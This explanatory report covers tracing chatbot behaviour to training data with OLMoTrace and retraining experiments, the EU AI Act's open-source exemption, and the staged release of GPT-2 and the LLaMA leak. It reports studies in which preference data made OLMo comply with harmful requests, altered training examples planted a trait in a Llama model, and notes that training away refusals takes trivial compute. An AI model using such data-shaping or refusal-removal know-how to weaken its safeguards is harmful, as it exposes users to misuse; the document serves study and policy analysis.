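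For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in 4.46 seconds on average. It is this fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase belongs, and repeats this about 40 times. The entries next to the phrase's place in the list share the most opening words with it, so one lookup for each starting position in the answer finds the longest match from there. The program therefore doesn't have to try all 105,000 or so possible stretches of an average answer.

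The documents are often relevant, but far from always. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the results for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored 2 or 3. A human expert who scored an earlier version gave slightly higher marks than GPT-4o. The team used GPT-4o's scores to choose the final settings, which probably inflates the reported scores a little.

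### A false date and its likely source

OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Liu (2025) explains in *Going beyond open data* that this was false, because the pre-training data stop in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in several post-training examples. Presumably someone had written these for another chatbot, or another chatbot had produced them. Ai2 then removed content with cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32B model.

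Liu adds that without the tool, even Ai2 could not have told where the answer came from. An outsider with only the weights could have found the error, but would have had to guess whether it came from a web page, a sample conversation or a faulty inference by the model. The published examples make a sample conversation the most likely source, since they contain the specific date and are about the same subject.

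### Why a match does not prove the cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. With trillions of tokens to search, the tool will find many phrases that the model would have written anyway. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly works out the number of ways to choose four things from ten:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

The whole line appears in the training data, and Liu concludes that the model could easily have memorised it. But the model could also have learnt the method from other calculations, in which case it would have written the line even if the training data had not contained it. OLMoTrace would show the same match in both cases.

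Some matches have nothing to do with the question. The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* describes an answer about Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary in which one highlighted phrase led to a document about the Soviet Union. A match also does not show that a statement is true. One of the sources for a claim about Seattle's Space Needle tower was somebody's blog.

The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on how high it ranked the true source. Much of the behaviour people want explained also isn't tied to particular wording, so if R1's less secure code for Tibetan clients came from its training data,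 no search for a phrase would find the cause.

### Removing data and retraining

A better test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. This requires the data, the training code and a checkpoint to restart from, so nobody outside DeepSeek could do it for R1.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes such an experiment on OLMo 2 7B. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found that this model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused earlier in its training. The change came with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Ai2 had published all 378,000 pairs, and the researchers worked through them as follows:

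1. They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. They recorded the model's activations for both answers, subtracted the earlier from the later, and averaged the results. This gave a direction b for the new behaviour.
2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, which gave a direction d.
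3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions agree, which is (b · d) / (|b| |d|). This number runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
4. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the preference training from the checkpoint just before it.
5. They compared the result with a model retrained on all the pairs, using 120 other prompts and 100 answers to each.

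The rate of harmful answers fell by 63%, and scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following did not drop. Since the two models differed only in the pairs they learnt from, the removed pairs must have caused much of the harmful behaviour. The experiment does not show how much any single pair contributed.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. When Goodfire swapped the labels on the 30,000 pairs instead of removing them, the rate fell by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the four worst reduced the rate by 84%. The behaviour therefore resulted largely from the choice of models to supply the answers, although nothing suggests that Ai2 foresaw the effect.

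Other Goodfire researchers looked for such effects before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) analysed which patterns separate preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, and found that models trained on it became easier to jailbreak. According to Ai2, their method also showed that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, an effect nobody would have thought to test for. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered about 5% of the training examples to display a trait such as overconfidence, and a Llama model trained on the altered data acquired the trait.

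### Behaviours that survive the removal of data

Many behaviours are harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 25,000 of its published sample conversations. They studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the conversations by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. They compared each result with a model trained after the same number of conversations had been removed at random.

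For most habits, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the conversations, at most about 50, contained "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 suspected conversations did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Removing every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. A model trained only on programming problems still learnt to present both sides and to give liberal-leaning answers.

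At least some of the ranking methods were not at fault. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers were what they call misaligned. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that a language model picked out reduced it to zero.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were already present after mid-training, which includes examples of instruction-following, and that almost any chat data will bring them out. They are cautious about this because they had the resources only for a lightweight form of training on about 1% of the fine-tuning data. Refusal was the exception, declining when they removed the conversations that the methods had picked. Goodfire's success also concerned refusals. Refusing may be a fairly separate habit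 that a model learns from identifiable examples, while much of its general manner comes from across its training data.

Even when a behaviour comes from the sample conversations, the cause may be the model that wrote the answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, compared training data for Google's Gemini with OLMo's. They traced one fault in Gemini, confusion about the current date, largely to the teacher model, which had written the sample answers. Leaving out some small sets of prompts did not fix the confusion, but having another teacher answer them did. This makes it less certain that deleting the cutoff dates was enough to correct OLMo's false date of August 2023. Liu does not report whether the 32B model stopped giving it.

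Retraining on the full pre-training text is too expensive for nearly everyone, so researchers use training-data attribution methods to estimate how much each document influences a model's predictions. Riedl (2026) applied one of these methods to Olmo 3 7B in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. The scores for single documents were too noisy, so Riedl grouped the text into 576 combinations of topic and format. The model's answers to questions about social situations depended on different parts of the text than its answers to science questions. Riedl then made the model "unlearn" influential topics through further training. Unlearning literature hurt its social reasoning more than unlearning random material did, which Riedl calls "partial causal validation".

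### What the checkpoints add

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, and so which data to search. Goodfire could compare OLMo 2 just before and after preference training. Only the later model complied with the harmful requests, so Goodfire had 378,000 preference pairs to examine instead of trillions of tokens. Anyone with only the finished weights would not have known at which stage the refusals weakened. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that his team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

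Rosser and Lee used checkpoints to separate habits that fine-tuning teaches from those it only brings out. They took answers from the Olmo 3 checkpoint saved just after fine-tuning on the sample conversations, cut each answer off just before the habit appeared, and had both that checkpoint and the mid-training one continue it. The mid-training checkpoint also showed most of the habits, but not refusal or the validation of feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two.

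Other researchers track how skills develop during pre-training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints for each of several models, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, to study the order in which skills emerge. Olmicro's 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, allow researchers to date a skill's emergence more precisely. Researchers can also restart training from any of these checkpoints with different data to test a suspected cause.

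### Why few makers publish this much

Published data can be used against the publisher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find. A company that withholds its data may have used the same material, but a novelist or a private citizen can't check. Competition is another reason to keep data secret, because a company that publishes would be giving its rivals data it had spent a great deal on choosing and cleaning. This matters less to a non-profit.

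Computing costs limit the organisations that are willing to publish. Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. That figure includes little of the earlier research. Few universities could pay this, and the companies that could easily afford it have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy. Olmicro partly addresses this problem, since pre-training its smallest model takes about a day on a single eight-chip machine.

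Publishing the data probably reduces Ai2's control over misuse only slightly, because Ai2 had already given up most of that control by releasing the weights. The early checkpoints save an attacker some work, because they date from before the model was trained to refuse, but many makers of open-weight models publish such a base version too.

Olmo 3.1 did well against open models of its own size. Its reasoning model scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 56.3% for the 32B model distilled from R1. It did worse on GPQA, a test of advanced science, with 57.5% against Qwen's 67.3%. But Ettinger and colleagues compared it only with open models of up to 70 billion weights. Olmo 3.1 is now a year old, and the leading hosted models of late 2026 are far ahead of all of these. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the team, argued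 at the launch that fully open models must compete with current ones, not merely reproduce models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The chatbots that outsiders can explain best are therefore not the ones most people use. Olmo has some users outside research, mainly where openness is required. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, the collaboration platform Nextcloud chose Olmo 3 for organisations that want to run AI on their own computers.

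## The EU AI Act: openness accepted in place of documentation

Few makers publish as much as Ai2 does with OLMo, and European law doesn't require them to. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It exempts some makers from documenting how they built and tested a model if they publish its weights under an open licence.

### The exchange in Article 53

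The relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots. Whoever develops such a model and offers it in the EU under their own name is its "provider". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five basic duties of a provider:

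- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model documentation of its abilities, limits and training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

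The Act waives the two documentation requirements (Article 53(2)) and the requirement to appoint a representative (Article 54(6)) for a model with a free and open-source licence, if the provider also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The lawmakers explain their reasoning in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the Act. Under Recital 102, publishing these items counts as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness". But the lawmakers concede in Recital 104 that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or show how the maker respected copyright, so the last two duties still apply.

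The waived documents would not have been public anyway, so ordinary outsiders lose no information through the exemption, and they get weights that a closed provider would have kept private. The regulator and the companies that build on the model do lose information. The Commission can still question an exempt provider, but the provider isn't required to have kept the records needed to answer, and the weights can't replace those records. A summary of DeepSeek-R1's training content is also unlikely to reveal whether someone labelled answers about Taiwan as unsafe.

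### What counts as open

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the exemption. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a model qualifies only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contain such a user threshold.

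The provider also may not make money from access to the model. This rules out charging for commercial use or offering the model only on a website that carries advertisements, but the provider may sell optional support.

This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since a maker can pass it without publishing the training code or a detailed description of the data. The guidelines also accept "specific, safety-oriented terms" against misuse, if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups, and let a maker verify users before a download. BLOOM's restrictions on use, which kept it from meeting the initiative's definition, might therefore be acceptable under the guidelines. Such terms may do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

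### Grading models by component

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, check what makers of "open" models disclose. In July 2023 they launched a public table called Opening Up ChatGPT, which soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 makers (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). They grade each component of a model separately as open, partly open or closed, so a maker can't present a whole model as open because it published one part. Lee and colleagues count 13 components, including the architecture's documentation, a data sheet and the licence.

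Dingemanse and Liesenfeld mention BloomZ and Llama as models a reader might want to compare. BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, should score well on most components because so much of BLOOM is public, but it should lose marks for its licence. Llama 2, which Meta released without the training data and under a restrictive licence, should score badly on most components.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call marketing such models as open source "open-washing". *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the charge as companies gaining the reputation and users that open source attracts without complying with its standards. It also quotes Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, who accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The AI Act adds a further reward by giving providers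 fewer duties if their models count as open.

In February 2025 the two researchers replaced their table with the European Open Source AI Index. That August the index's maintainers accused the software company Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo. In December 2025 they judged that the French company Mistral's Mistral 3 models filled a gap for powerful European models but set no new standard for openness. They last updated the index's content in July 2026.

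Llama 2 would fail the Act's test of openness because of its licence. R1 would pass because it has a permissive licence, even though its training data and training code are not public. A model can therefore count as open in law while its maker keeps secret most of what an outsider would need to trace its behaviour to a decision. However, the grades measure how much a maker discloses, not how much the disclosed parts explain, and outsiders learnt a great deal about R1 from its weights alone.

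The best reply to the charge of open-washing is that published weights are useful even without the training data. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can compare a maker's claims with the model's actual behaviour and test it with the tools an attacker would use. People can also adapt the model to languages its maker neglected, or run it on their own premises when sensitive data must stay there. Openness can therefore replace documentation of what a model does, as Article 53(2) assumes, but mostly not documentation of what its maker did.

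A second argument for the exemption is that full documentation, kept up to date for as long as the model is available, is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a volunteer group or a four-person company. If such developers stopped publishing, outsiders would have neither the documents nor the weights. (Pure hobbyists may not be covered by the rules, which apply to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.) The argument seems sound for small models, though a short public account of the training would cost a small developer little and would help outsiders with questions they can't answer from the weights.

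The remaining duties are not trivial either. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes publicly funded European research groups that face copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty when developing open models.

### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

Providers of models "with systemic risk" do not get the exemption. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

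Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model which generates text is general-purpose at all. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

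N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only those. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so it comes to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴, well above the lower figure and about an eighth of the higher one.

A provider can dispute the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for taking a model out of the class. This is particularly sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards.

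The exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk, because it rests on transparency. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid lets researchers study the danger but doesn't reduce it. Providers of these models must therefore test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

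Some of these duties suit hosted models much better than open ones. A maker of open weights can't see how people use the copies, so it will hear of many incidents from the news, if at all, and once the weights are published, no one needs to steal them. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice that accompanies the Act recognises that open models are hard to monitor, and encourages their makers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning those who build on the model. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that makers of open weights should react to signs of danger at a lower level of capability than makers of hosted models.

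### Two hypothetical releases

Suppose a four-person company in Seoul trains a chatbot model with 4 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, so the model is probably general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold. A large American company trains a model with 300 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Both companies publish their weights, along with the required information, under a licence that passes the Commission's test.

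| Duty | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Waived | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Representative in the EU | Waived | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Notifying the Commission | Not required | Required within two weeks, possibly before training ends |
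| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, security | Not required | Required |

If the Korean company began charging business users for the model, it would lose the exemption and have to meet the first three duties as well. If it had trained the model on only 1 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10²², and probably none of the duties in the table would apply. The American company gains nothing under these rules by publishing.

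### Who answers for an altered model

Anyone can fine-tune either model, and the Act does not specify when that person becomes the provider of a new one. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If someone can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

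For the Korean model, the threshold is 8 × 10²² operations. By the same formula, training away its refusals with 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is a millionth of the original training and less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. Someone who does this and posts the altered chatbot will therefore almost certainly have none of the duties of a model provider.

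The Commission's underlying standard is broader than the figure and covers any significant change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the American law firm Orrick, notes that factors other than computing power could make a change significant. Removing a frontier model's refusals might qualify, but the Commission says in its FAQ that it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. Orrick also finds it unclear whether several smaller modifications by the same person count together.

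A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

Below the threshold, the original maker remains responsible for the model it released. The maker of a frontier model must assess risks throughout the model's life, and it can easily foresee that people will remove the model's refusals. The maker of a small open model has no such duty, so nobody has to assess the altered copy under these rules. Someone who turns that copy into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, and other laws still apply to harm people do with it.

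The rule spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes. But it applies according to how much effort a change takes, and the changes that matter most for misuse take very little effort.

### What was in force by December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, including R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for many high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to 2027 and 2028. The Omnibus did not change the open-source exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which marks the Omnibus's changes to the text, shows none in that article.

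The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the higher figure applies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

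*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still gathering information and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, for instance about computing power and test results. Open weights help with part of this, because anyone can count a published model's weights and repeat many of the tests. But outsiders must still rely on the maker for the number of training tokens, which they need to estimate computing power.

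The Commission's strongest power, recalling a model, is the least suited to open models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would end the use of a hosted model, but not the use of open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

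## GPT-2 and LLaMA: two attempts to share a model and keep control

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a developer that wants to share a model and still limit its use has to act before or during the release. OpenAI tried this in 2019 by publishing four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, one at a time from smallest to largest. Meta tried it in 2023 by giving LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. But outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and someone put LLaMA's weights online within about a week.

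### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good result. It was not itself a chatbot, but other people soon built chatbots on it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company could imagine:

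- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money.

OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only the smallest version. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it gave the method a name, staged release, which means publishing a family of models gradually so that people can study the effects of one before the next comes out. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, give the sizes and dates:

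| Month in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models. OpenAI released the smaller models first because it feared misuse. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so a spammer would have to discard less of their output.

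### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but very few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out. The discussion had declined by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage had prompted the discussion, and that the people involved knew too little about machine learning to do much. They admit that such monitoring would miss state-backed groups and skilled criminals, who don't plan in public.

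Four research institutions studied the larger GPT-2 models before their release. Under OpenAI's standard contract, a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI's November post gives average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small gain in the last step as a reason to release the largest model. Less reassuringly, a Middlebury Institute group that studies terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version then produced propaganda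 consistent with its material. The other two partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied bias and the detection of fine-tuned output.

OpenAI also built a detector that distinguished the largest model's text from human text about 95% of the time. Because people write most of the text on a website, a detector this accurate can still flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 of the GPT-2 posts and 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

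### Outsiders rebuild GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling, trained a full-size model with 1.5 billion weights and put it online, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from Ai2 and the University of Washington, and collected their own web pages by following popular links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000. On most test texts, the students' model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's.

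Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also rebuilt the model and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he wrote that his copy performed significantly worse than the original.

OpenAI had expected some replication of GPT-2 and wanted only to limit how many organisations could do it at first. That limit lasted about six months. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects that the secrecy shortened it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that there would probably have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

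Falling costs would have ended the advantage anyway. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy reported that he could train a model scoring higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in about three hours for $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of rebuilding a model halves in nine months, the length of OpenAI's delay.

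### Whether the caution was needless

When OpenAI published the largest model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding does not show whether the delay worked or there had been nothing to fear, because the model that worried OpenAI was not public for most of the nine months.

The Brown copy is slight evidence that the delay wasn't what prevented misuse. It had made a full-size model available to anyone since August, and OpenAI still saw no misuse by November. But the period was short, many potential abusers may not have known of the copy, and OpenAI could not see what the most capable groups were doing.

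Later events are stronger evidence against the original fear. According to Clark, everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks OpenAI made the mistake of imagining what a group as skilled as itself could do with the model. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. The most disruptive use by 2024, which OpenAI had not listed, was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online. Clark's account is more credible than most because he was criticising his own work.

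So the caution was probably unnecessary for GPT-2 itself, though nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and its drawbacks were modest. Researchers had the smaller models and, from May, about 250,000 sample texts from each size of model. Some people valued the exercise mainly as practice. MIT Technology Review quotes Clark as saying that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. Oren Etzioni, then head of Ai2, applauded the gradual release in the same article but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

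In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, which let it monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access. Solaiman found that other makers of large language models also restricted access more often after GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss after testing how dangerous an attacker could make it. Its leading models in 2026 are still available only as hosted services.

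### LLaMA: access by application

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It wanted researchers without large computers to be able to study such models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it chose a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and would decide on each application individually. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, unlike users of a hosted model.

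On 3 March, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the weights. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* notes that Meta had begun taking requests for access only a week earlier. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so deleting the link does not delete the file. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody asked Meta to add the link to its own GitHub page. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta also sent takedown requests, but by then users had adapted the model to run on widely available hardware.

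A leak was likely from the start, given how many people were to have copies. If each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is 2% with four recipients and 92% with 500. The 0.5% is illustrative, and Meta's announcement did not say how many people it would approve. OpenAI had four partners for GPT-2, some of which may have had only a secure connection to the larger models and no copy. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that every additional partner makes a leak more likely. The weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, also leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company first offered the model as a hosted service.

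Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. This is a little too harsh, because curious hobbyists could download it just as easily. The AI researcher Shawn Presser was soon posting LLaMA's imitations of *Star Trek* characters. Those who stayed away were mainly people with a reason to respect the licence.

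### Alpaca: a withdrawn demonstration and a public recipe

LLaMA could continue text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University showed how little that took. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe the recipe:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers, which people had written for an earlier project.
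2. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 more instructions with answers. This cost less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results. It took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

Five of Alpaca's authors then compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, the judges had a stake in the outcome, and the questions needed only a single answer. Alpaca also made things up more often than OpenAI's model. Still, the team had built a usable chatbot for less than $600.

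Stanford let the public try Alpaca on a website. As safeguards, it filtered content with OpenAI's moderation service and watermarked Alpaca's text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that others could recognise it. It closed the site on 21 March, eight days after the launch, although the Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it was less than a week. The researchers cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. Gizmodo also named false statements as a reason. The researchers had acknowledged that problem at launch, with an example in which Alpaca gets the capital of Tanzania wrong.

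Closing the site ended everyone's use of Stanford's copy, but the training examples and code stayed public. Anyone with the leaked weights could build another Alpaca without the filter or the watermark, and would pay only the $100 for fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues had foreseen this, but judged that the recipe was so simple that publishing the data and code added little risk, and that researchers would gain a lot from a standard model to study.

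### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 to ask for an explanation. They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and accused it of apparently failing to carry out "any meaningful risk assessment". As an example, they had asked ChatGPT and LLaMA for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse, which explains the difference but doesn't make the senators' worry less reasonable.

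The senators had little actual misuse to report. They cited people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and the closure of Alpaca. Among other things, they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it was tracking misuse, and why it had not kept the model on its own computers and let researchers connect to it.

Supporters of open-source software took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called it "politics of intimidation". He said open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and makers of proprietary software see it as competition. VentureBeat reported that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

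Despite the letter, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, including versions trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and allowed most companies to use the models commercially. It no longer tried to choose who could have the weights, and relied instead on trained refusals and licence terms. It published Llama 3 and Llama 4 in much the same way. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in April 2026 the company launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights.

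### The arguments for and against release

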